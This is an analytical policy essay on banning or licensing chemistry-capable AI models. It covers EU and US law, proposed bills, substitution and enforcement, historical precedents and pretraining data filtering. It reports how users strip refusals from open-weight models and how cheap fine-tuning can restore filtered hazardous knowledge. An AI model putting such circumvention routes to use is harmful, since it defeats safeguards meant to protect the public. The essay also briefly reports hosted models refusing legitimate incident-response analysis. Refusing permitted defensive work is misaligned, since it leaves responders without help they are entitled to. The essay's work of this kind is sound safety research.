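When the European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, its list of prohibited practices, in Article 5, included social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation but not chemistry. The Act addresses chemical risk through its duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork but not from these duties.

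A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. It names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among those every signatory has to assess, including the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers to making or using such weapons. A signatory has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and should not put a model on the market if the risk is higher. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine providers that do not comply. European law therefore allows regulators to remove a model because of its chemical risk, but only case by case, and does not make strong chemistry skills unlawful in themselves.

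A toxicity predictor or synthesis planner is usually too narrow to be a general-purpose model, so these duties would not apply to it. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. This includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical weapon and so contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. A developer breaks this law by failing to publish or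 report what it should, not following its own plan, or misleading people about the risk, but not by training a model that is good at chemistry.

The 50-person threshold suits a law about catastrophes, but it excludes many past chemical attacks. The nerve-agent poisonings in and near Salisbury, England, in 2018 killed one person and left four others seriously ill. A model that could help only with attacks of that size would fall outside California's definition.

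New York came closer to a ban. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from chemical weapons. Later amendments replaced that prohibition with duties modelled on California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. A federal law could override all three states' laws, according to a congressional office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

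Among current laws, export controls deal most directly with chemical-weapons technology. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons, lists precursors, equipment, and related technology and software. US rules also require a licence for almost any item if the exporter knows it is for chemical weapons, which is another test of purpose. But these regimes generally exclude information that is already public. A developer that posts model weights online for anyone to download may therefore fall outside a control that would apply if it sent the same files privately to a foreign customer.

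In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two hosted models, on grounds unrelated to chemistry. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Greenberg Traurig's law-firm note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic described the government's concern as a possible way around the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks.

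The restriction lasted 18 days. The letter withdrawing it was dated 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The episode suggests that the US government could take a hosted chemistry model out of use within days, without a new law or an agreed test of what the model can do. The same order would have achieved much less if people had already downloaded the weights.

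### Proposals for bans and licences

No government, legislator or organisation appears to have proposed an outright ban on chemistry-capable models. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists bills in the US Congress as of 3 August, includes none, although the firm selects the bills it covers and may have left one out. For now, a general ban is mainly a theoretical extreme that helps to show what policymakers would give up by choosing a milder option.

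Chaudhry and Klein's proposal is probably the most restrictive one that mentions chemistry specifically, but it would still let companies build and sell models that are good at chemistry. Besides the limits on training data and on the release of weights, it would require developers to test general models for chemical-weapons uses before launch and to register large training runs. It would also make developers strictly liable when their systems facilitate an attack, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

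The broadest proposed ban on AI models is American and does not mention chemistry. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. On 3 September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's office still described the bill as forthcoming. The bill would stop some chemistry-capable chatbots because their general abilities are advanced, but it would not affect a program that can only predict toxicity, however dangerous its predictions.

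Other bills resemble licensing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute limit to go through a federal evaluation programme before deploying a model, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. Steptoe also lists an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical means to suspend or shut down their systems and would let the government order action after an incident.

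The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, is the most developed of these. According to Steptoe's summary, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill's earlier discussion draft counted help with developing a weapon of mass destruction as a catastrophic risk, using the same thresholds as California of 50 people and $1 billion. If the final law keeps that definition, the government could temporarily ban a particular model because of its chemistry capabilities.

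But the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it would not cover small chemistry programs. The bill was also still changing at the end of November. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, had published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes.

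## The argument for a ban, premise by premise

Since nobody appears to have proposed a general ban on chemistry-capable models, nobody has had to defend one in detail. A careful defence would probably run like this:

1. A chemical weapon can do grave harm that is hard to undo.
2. Milder measures, such as refusals, user checks and controls on materials, fail too often.
3. A ban would keep the capability from some people who would otherwise misuse it.
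4. The harm this prevents is greater than the good the ban destroys.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the harm were small or reversible, governments could wait and punish offenders afterwards. If milder measures worked well enough, a ban would provide the same protection with more drawbacks. If a ban didn't keep the capability from anyone dangerous, it would have drawbacks and no benefits. And if the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, a ban would leave people worse off even if it stopped some attacks.

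Anderljung and Hazell set similar conditions for restricting what AI can do. Other interventions must be insufficient, the potential harm must be high, and there must be a targeted way to intervene. The third condition is the hardest for a ban to meet.

### How grave the harm is

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Anderljung and Hazell argue that the damage is hard to limit once such an attack begins, because an attacker can choose from a vast number of targets. They think the authorities should act as early as possible, ideally while the attacker is still planning, because punishment comes too late to help the victims.

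That is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but arguments for extreme precautions usually rely on harms that could grow without limit. The damage from a chemical is limited because it cannot multiply as a pathogen can. A small chance of a pandemic could justify extreme precautions, but the same chance of a chemical attack justifies less, even though the attack would be terrible.

Publishing a model's weights is also hard to undo, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as irreversible. A provider can withdraw a hosted model after a mistake, and a legislature can repeal a bad ban, although nobody can recover the research lost in the meantime. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger argument against releasing a dangerous model's weights than against building the model or hosting it.

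### Do milder measures fail too often?

Many safeguards depend on guessing what a user intends. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a network. The person could be a criminal or a security professional looking for weaknesses, and the developer often lacks the context to tell which. The questions in DualChem are ambiguous in the same way.

Open-weight models have a further weakness because users can remove their refusals. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of medium-sized open-weight models, describes the developer's own tests of versions without refusals. These versions produced realistic-looking recipes for chemical and other weapons, but none that the testers examined was sufficient for making a weapon at home or went beyond what is already on the web. The complete failure of the safeguard therefore mattered little in these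 tests, but it might matter more with a more capable model.

Under a ban, inspectors don't have to judge why people used a model. They only have to find out whether a company offered or published a forbidden one. A general ban may also be easier to verify than a safeguard that permits some uses and blocks others. Barnett and colleagues argue that rival governments could easily confirm for themselves a moratorium on making new AI chips, whereas checking that existing chips run only permitted work is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) likewise treats shutting a data centre down completely as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubt.

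But an advanced chip factory is huge, rare and easy to see, whereas skill at chemistry is a disputed property that shows up only in tests. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits the computation used in training, although its drafters would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting system can do. The bright-line argument is weaker for chemistry than for chips because computation is a poor guide to chemical danger and chemical skill is hard to define.

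Bright lines can also make evasion easier. Anderljung and Hazell point out that people can stay just within a very precise rule and still do harm, which is why tax authorities avoid explaining exactly how they detect fraud.

The milder measures also include controls unrelated to chatbots, which Anderljung and Hazell think are probably more important for preventing the misuse of toxin-predicting AI. For example, companies that make chemicals to order could screen orders and cooperate with the police when a customer asks for something highly dangerous. To show that milder measures fail, a supporter of a ban would have to show that these controls fail too.

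The OPCW working group worries that remote laboratories weaken the monitoring of purchases, which gives some support to that claim. But the group also cites reviews that stress that controls within the laboratories' own platforms are increasingly important, including checks on who logs in, records of what they do and controls on the jobs they submit. Until laboratories have tried these measures widely, it is too early to conclude that everything short of a ban fails.

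A better argument for a common legal limit is that developers judge their own releases against a baseline that each release can raise. Reflection AI measured Beam's weapons risk against the open-weight models already available, but once Beam is public, it becomes part of the baseline for the next developer. Companies could each add a small, defensible amount of risk until open-weight models as a group became dangerous.

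*Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a related problem, in which one company withholds a model as too dangerous and another publishes a comparable one after minimal evaluation. A shared rule could solve both problems, but it would not have to be a ban. The think tank recommends a tiered system in which developers may release more capable models openly if they can show that this is safe.

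### Who would lose the capability?

A ban prevents misuse only if some dangerous people cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. Its value therefore depends on substitution, which is when users switch from a restricted model to another model or source.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to compare how quickly different groups find substitutes for a withheld AI model. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ and the chance of having found one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of the adversaries would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. At these rates, withholding a model would delay defenders more than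 adversaries.

These rates are assumptions, and Commey lists the real rates among the quantities nobody has measured. The calculation mainly shows that supporters of a ban need to say whom it would delay and for how long. A state might steal a model, train its own or buy access through an intermediary, while a small laboratory that develops antidotes may have none of those options.

Commey's analysis also includes opportunists, who would misuse a model that was easy to obtain but would not try hard to find one. Their substitution rate may be close to zero, so withholding a model could deny them nearly all of its help. Anderljung and Hazell rely on this kind of effect when they answer the objection that determined people would train their own toxin-predicting models. They reply that even if some did, reducing the number of people capable of causing harm would still be desirable.

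Their reply is sound, because a measure can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. How much the reply helps the case for a ban depends on what the people stopped by the ban could have done with the model. The biology trial described earlier gives some reason to doubt that complete novices would get far, while a state programme can hire chemists. A ban would probably matter most for people in between, who have some chemical training but no expert colleagues and little ability to run a large model themselves. The case for a ban is much stronger if many such people want a weapon, but nobody has a good estimate of how many do.

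### How close the substitutes are

Substitutes for the best hosted models arrive quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

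Estimates of the gap vary by subject and date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Neither figure is specific to chemistry, so the gap in dangerous chemical skills could be longer or shorter.

If downloadable models trailed hosted ones by four months in chemistry, and a hosted model first gave dangerous help in January, a downloadable model might give similar help by May. Banning only the hosted model would therefore delay access to that help by a few months. The delay might be longer if developers of downloadable models rely on training them on the answers of stronger hosted models (distillation), because a ban would remove that source. But a country that banned only its own hosted models might not delay access at all, because users could immediately switch to a hosted model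 abroad.

Someone who downloads a model may also be unable to run it. Commey reports that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips, far more than a home user has. Cloud companies can run such models for their customers, but a government could forbid companies in its own territory from doing so. Hardware requirements give only temporary protection, however. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier AI within a year.

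Hosting sites can remove a model, although nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A ban imposed after a model's release could therefore still hinder these users, but a determined person would only need to find one surviving copy.

Other countries would also have to join the ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that Chinese developers have become particularly important providers of open-weight models. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China's government cannot use its rules for public AI services to recall copies held abroad.

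Even a worldwide ban would leave textbooks, patents and research papers in place. It would remove only the help a model adds, such as finding relevant facts quickly or suggesting why an experiment failed. A ban would therefore achieve little if the danger comes mostly from published facts, and more if it comes from expert advice that adapts to a user's mistakes.

### What enforcement would require

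Barnett and colleagues distinguish three things that authorities might need to be able to restrict: training, post-training and use. To ban chemistry-capable models, authorities would also need to control publication.

| Activity | What authorities would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large new model | A compute limit, records of chip sales and inspections of data centres | The limit would miss small chemistry programs |
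| Retraining an existing model | A way to find small groups of chips, or models that resist retraining | Neither is reliable yet |
| Publishing weights | A ban on release and the power to order websites to remove files | Copies survive |
| Using a model | Providers' records, or control over private computers | Private use leaves few traces |

Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdles to limiting open release or inspecting data centres. Their lowest category of readiness includes controls built into chips and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that chip controls are feasible in principle but unevenly mature.

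Hidden computers are harder to find when a training run needs fewer of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty would start monitoring training runs at 10²² operations, which, according to the treaty, 16 of those chips can perform in about a week. The smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect holds more than 600 times as many chips.

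Retraining a model in chemistry could take much less computation. Suppose a developer trained a seven-billion-parameter model once on 1.28 million chemistry questions and answers, the number Chemma's developers used, and each was about 200 tokens long. By the usual rule of thumb, this would take around 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the monitoring level. It would also be possible on consumer hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

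Authorities could realistically enforce a ban against large developers, public websites and companies that sell access. That would matter because most people use mainstream products and most companies obey the law. But authorities would struggle to stop people from retraining and using models privately, and the people most willing to break the law would be the most likely to do both.

### What happened with earlier limits

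Governments have tried before to stop dangerous technical capabilities from spreading. Their results depended heavily on whether they controlled knowledge, materials or both.

With cryptography, the United States mainly tried to control knowledge and software. For decades it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence, and many companies sold deliberately weakened versions abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread overseas. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters later published PGP's source code as a book, which volunteers abroad scanned back into a computer. Federal courts in the Bernstein and Junger cases treated source code as constitutionally protected speech, but neither case settled how far the government could restrict it.

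The government dropped most limits on retail and open-source encryption in January 2000, by which time banks and online shops depended on it. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted encryption weakened to meet those limits, which allowed attackers to break connections that users thought were secure.

Governments controlled both the knowledge and the material needed to make nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made weapon-design information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Secrecy alone was a weak barrier. In a US government experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience used public sources to produce a bomb design that experts judged credible. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case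 after a newspaper printed similar information.

The physicists still had no enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which international inspectors monitor in most countries. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. Alliances and treaties probably helped keep the number low, so the difference can't be attributed to material controls alone. Detailed engineering knowledge also mattered at times. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, which helped Pakistan enrich uranium, and his network later sold the technology to other states.

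Governments have controlled chemical weapons mainly by regulating materials, facilities and purposes, and have left most chemical knowledge open. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not make chemistry textbooks secret, yet by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The treaty did not end chemical attacks, and international investigators found that Syrian government forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013.

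These cases favour controlling materials over controlling knowledge, especially when the knowledge has many legitimate users. The best reply is that training a frontier model also requires something scarce, namely thousands of advanced chips from very few suppliers. A government could therefore control the production of large models somewhat as it controls enriched uranium. After training, though, the weights are a file that anyone can copy, and the smaller chemistry programs never needed scarce chips. A ban modelled on nuclear controls could slow the creation of new frontier models, but once someone published a model's weights, the ban would face the same problem as the limits on encryption.

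### Would the gain exceed the loss?

Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging a measure by comparing the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. They also suggest comparing how much the measure reduces misuse with how much it reduces legitimate use.

A ban that worked perfectly would end both legitimate use and misuse, so it would not be targeted at all. It would be worthwhile only if a model's misuse did more harm than all its legitimate use did good. If dangerous users found substitutes more easily than ordinary chemists, misuse would have to be even more harmful to justify the ban. Anderljung and Hazell think some systems do more harm than good, such as an app for making fake nude pictures of real people. They do not say this of drug-discovery AI, but they argue that even if its benefits outweigh the harm from misuse, that harm could be severe enough to justify a lot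 of effort on a targeted safeguard.

Commey finds that each of four release policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted weights, is best under some assumptions, so neither secrecy nor openness is always best. The choice depends on how much AI helps attackers, how much it helps everyone else and how lasting the damage would be. Much of the benefit is in ordinary chemistry, but some is in defence against chemical weapons.

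### Defenders need the same tools

The OPCW working group recommended that the organisation itself explore AI tools for more than the mapping of compounds and production routes described earlier. These could include models that predict how toxic and stable the compounds are and how instruments could detect them. Inspectors could then recognise a threat that nobody had used before.

This is close to what the MegaSyn researchers did, except that the OPCW would use the results for protection. Under a ban without exemptions, states that ignored the law could continue their own searches, while inspectors would know less about what to look for.

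Defenders may also need a model during an emergency, when there is no time to dispute a refusal with the provider. After AI agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff asked commercial hosted models to help analyse the attack. Commey recounts that the models refused requests containing real attack commands, and that the team finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own computers. A laboratory trying to identify an unknown poison could meet similar refusals. One cybersecurity case does not show how often this would happen in chemistry, but it is a good reason to arrange access for responders in advance.

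Giving defenders a temporary head start would be less useful in chemistry than in cybersecurity. Commey explains that early access gives defenders an exclusive advantage only if they can put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and the public release occurs. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but updating a chemical detector takes longer and developing an antidote can take years, so chemical defenders would need lasting access.

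### When exemptions turn a ban into licensing

A ban that exempted the OPCW and government defence laboratories would also have to exempt the private companies that sell them equipment and software. Hospitals and poison centres have a similar claim to exemption. So do drug companies, which need toxicity predictors to protect patients, and university chemists, who do much of the research that those companies use. Developers would also need permission to train the models and sell them to all these users.

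These exemptions would turn the ban into a licensing system, which decides who may build and use chemistry-capable models and on what conditions. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets states keep small, declared amounts of its most tightly controlled chemicals for research, medicine or protection, subject to inspection. Inspectors can weigh a chemical to check whether any is missing, but this kind of check would not work for a model, because a licensed laboratory could copy it and still have the original. A licence for model weights would therefore need to require strong security against theft and leaks.

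Licensing still differs from letting companies choose their own safeguards, because applicants would have to show a legitimate need and a regulator could refuse or withdraw permission. If officials granted licences readily, the system would burden chemists little but might also stop few attackers. Stricter licensing would protect more but come closer to a real ban, with most of the same drawbacks. Small laboratories would probably suffer first, because they have fewer staff to handle applications.

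These objections are weaker against a ban on publishing the weights of models with proven dangerous chemical abilities than against a general ban. Publication is visible to authorities and irreversible, and licensed users could keep working through hosted services or secure copies. Such a ban would still require cooperation from other countries and a credible test for danger. It would also deprive researchers of models they could inspect and adapt freely, a loss that would be hard to justify if developers could remove the dangerous knowledge before release.

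## Removing dangerous chemistry from the training data

Data filtering is attractive for open-weight models because users can train away a refusal, but they would have to teach the model any knowledge it never acquired. The protection this gives depends on how cleanly a developer can separate dangerous text from ordinary chemistry, and on how much work it takes to teach the model what was left out.

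### From a definition to a trained model

A developer first defines the unwanted content, which might be done with a written policy, a list of terms, a set of example documents, or a cut-off on a measured property such as toxicity. A program then scores every document for how well it fits the definition, and the developer deletes those that score above a chosen threshold. After training a model on the remaining documents, the developer tests it for both the unwanted knowledge and the knowledge it should keep. These tests mean little without a second model trained in the same way on unfiltered data, because a low score on hazardous questions may only show that the model is weak overall.

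Searching for listed words takes the least computing of any way to score documents, but it works badly for chemistry. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), which describes a way to search language models' training text, reports very high counts for some common compounds that can also be used in making weapons. Most of those mentions probably have nothing to do with weapons. Rarer terms clearly linked to chemical weapons also appeared often in languages other than English, so an English word list would miss those mentions.

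A classifier, a model trained to sort documents into categories, can take context into account but takes more computation to run than a keyword filter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods to filter out text related to biological threats. A language model extracted key terms from about 24,000 biology documents. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training data, passed without further checks. A classifier could then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to delete. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

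Deleting documents also shrinks the training data, and much of the deleted text is science. A filtered model could therefore do worse simply because it was trained on less text. O'Brien and colleagues replaced some of the deleted text with scientific documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved.

### Choosing the threshold

No classifier is perfect, so every threshold lets some hazardous documents through and deletes some harmless ones. Suppose a developer has a million documents, and 1,000 of them contain hazardous chemistry. These invented figures show what three thresholds might do:

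| Threshold | Hazardous documents deleted | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: delete only the clearest cases | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Medium | 900 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Low: delete anything suspicious | 990 | 10 | 50,000 |

Moving the threshold from high to medium removes about nine harmless documents for each extra hazardous one caught, and moving it from medium to low removes more than 500. Hazardous documents are so rare that, even with a small error rate, the harmless documents removed by mistake soon outnumber them.

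In this example the low threshold deletes about 5% of all documents. The losses would be uneven, because the harmless documents most likely to score highly are about toxicology, pesticides and medicinal chemistry. If 80,000 of the million documents were about chemistry and all the losses came from that group, the developer would have deleted more than 60% of the harmless chemistry.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm the missed documents can do. Ten missed documents may be enough to do harm if they repeat the same crucial facts, but missing 100 might matter much less if the danger lies in combining many scattered details.

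### Deleting or blurring chemical measurements

Specialised chemistry models often learn from tables that pair molecules with laboratory measurements, so a developer can filter by the measured value. Campbell and colleagues compared omitting the sensitive entries with keeping them but adding random errors, or noise, so that researchers could publish a dataset without revealing its most dangerous part. The method is meant to hinder individuals and small groups who might build their own models from public data. Campbell and colleagues did not expect it to stop a state, which might recreate the data.

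They judged success by mean squared error, the average squared gap between a prediction and the true value. They wanted this error to be much larger for sensitive molecules than for the others:

E[(prediction − true value)² | sensitive] ≫ E[(prediction − true value)² | not sensitive]

Squared error comes partly from bias, a consistent tendency to miss in one direction, and partly from variance, the scatter between models trained on different samples. In theory, noise in the measurements should mainly increase variance. Noise in the descriptions of the molecules should increase both and pull extreme predictions toward the average.

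Campbell and colleagues tried this on three tasks of increasing difficulty. They first fitted a curve to points from a known cubic equation, repeating the fit 100 times with 25 points each. They then trained a small neural network on 500 invented data points with 50 inputs each. Only the third task used real chemistry. A network that represents molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds predicted lipophilicity, a measure of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. They treated every value above a cut-off as sensitive, tried four different cut-offs, and added noise by swapping molecules for others of varying similarity.

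Omission worked well on the real molecules, and the paper calls it an effective baseline. Noise in the descriptions of the molecules could match it, but noise in the measurements alone did little. Omission did less well on the simpler tasks. On the curve, it also made predictions outside the sensitive region less stable, and on the invented data it damaged sensitive predictions less than noisy inputs did. The main advantage of noise over omission is that a developer can adjust the amount.

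The paper concludes that omitting sensitive data often increases variance enough to mitigate dual use, but its experiments don't establish that. They used lipophilicity as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous property, and nobody tried to misuse the resulting models. Mean squared error may also be the wrong measure of danger. If noise compressed the predictions but kept them in the same order, the error would be large, but someone could still find the most toxic compound at the top of the list. A better test would measure whether the model could still rank sensitive molecules correctly.

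Toxicity would also be a harder case than lipophilicity because drug companies need accurate predictions in the sensitive region. A model trained on flattened data could make a very poisonous compound look only moderately harmful. Campbell and colleagues stress that accurate toxicity predictors help prevent accidental harm. A developer might reduce the conflict by blurring the data for only the most lethal compounds, so that the model could still identify them as dangerous without predicting which of two deadly compounds was more toxic. Nobody appears to have tested whether that is possible.

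### Anthropic's experiment with weapons-related text

The published language-model experiment closest to chemistry comes from Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch. They describe the models as medium-sized but do not give the number of parameters.

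The researchers tried six kinds of classifier, from simple searches for hazardous names to large language models with written instructions. They tested five of them on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model, and compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that were harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written policy, scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

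They also added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on what the small classifier flagged. Unexpectedly, models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents used to compare the classifiers. A high F1 score therefore does not guarantee a good filter, and a developer has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

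With the best filter, accuracy on hazardous questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test described earlier, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing would score 25%. Anthropic reports this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The filtered model got about three fewer questions right in every hundred than the unfiltered one. If each model either knew an answer or guessed at random, filtering cut the share of known answers from about 12% to 8%, so most of the measured hazardous knowledge remained.

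Filtering at the chosen threshold did not significantly reduce performance in general knowledge, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Mathematics results varied too much between thresholds to show a clear pattern. Overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology, as expected from the invented example.

This is encouraging evidence that some separation is possible, but the unfiltered model knew so little that there wasn't much to remove. Recent open-weight models score above 75% on WMDP's chemistry questions. It is unclear whether a filter that removed a third of a weak model's lead over guessing could do the same to one of them, or whether the filtered model would keep its knowledge of ordinary chemistry. Chen and colleagues also published only a combined score for weapons knowledge, so the effect on chemistry alone is unknown.

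### Filtering single words

A filter that removes whole documents may discard a lot of harmless text to remove one dangerous paragraph, or miss the paragraph because the rest of the document is harmless. Models can learn even from small fragments, as when OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens (words or parts of words). They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology, the most closely related field.

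The classifier labels each token by reading the text on both sides of it, since a word such as "virus" may refer to a disease or to computer security. The developer can then keep a flagged token in the text without training the model to predict it, or replace it with a blank marker. Both methods keep the surrounding sentences in the training data.

Filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents did for the same loss of medical ability. The advantage was largest in the biggest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Replacing tokens left that model about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, while filtering documents left it about as bad as one trained with roughly one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores fell slightly in biology and did not noticeably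 change in other sciences.

Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, because the unfiltered models learned medicine much faster than the filtered ones. Roland and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in language models of up to five billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

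When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier could compensate by deleting more text and training a larger model, which might learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text. But this also lowered performance in all subjects, and developers of small chemistry programs may not have the spare data or computing power to make up the loss.

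Replacing medical tokens in the training data unexpectedly made it easier to teach models to refuse medical questions, even though the models knew less about medicine. After some training in refusing these questions, they refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary requests. Models trained on data filtered by document did much worse, and refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

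### How much retraining restores the knowledge

The strongest evidence that the effects of filtering can last comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which tested biology, not chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter deleted every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data and 9% of those in a final stage of training. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and deleted about 5% of that stage's documents.

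The researchers found no overall decline in unrelated abilities, and checked ordinary biology separately. Before measuring hazardous knowledge, they had to fix the biology section of the WMDP test, because someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46%, well above chance. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made another version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

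The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biology papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards.

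Maiwald and colleagues estimate that retraining the model for ten thousand steps would take about ten hours on a single specialised AI chip and cost roughly $50. By their reading, this is enough to recover what the filter removed. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the model's original training data. The estimate assumes that the person already has suitable documents and knows how to train a model.

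Those assumptions could matter more than the computing cost. Someone retraining a chemistry model would need a good collection of the material the developer removed. A person who had one might be able to learn the facts without the model, although the model could still make them easier to use. Collecting the material mostly takes effort if it is freely available, but if it is rare or secret, filtering could protect a model far better than one would expect from the computing cost.

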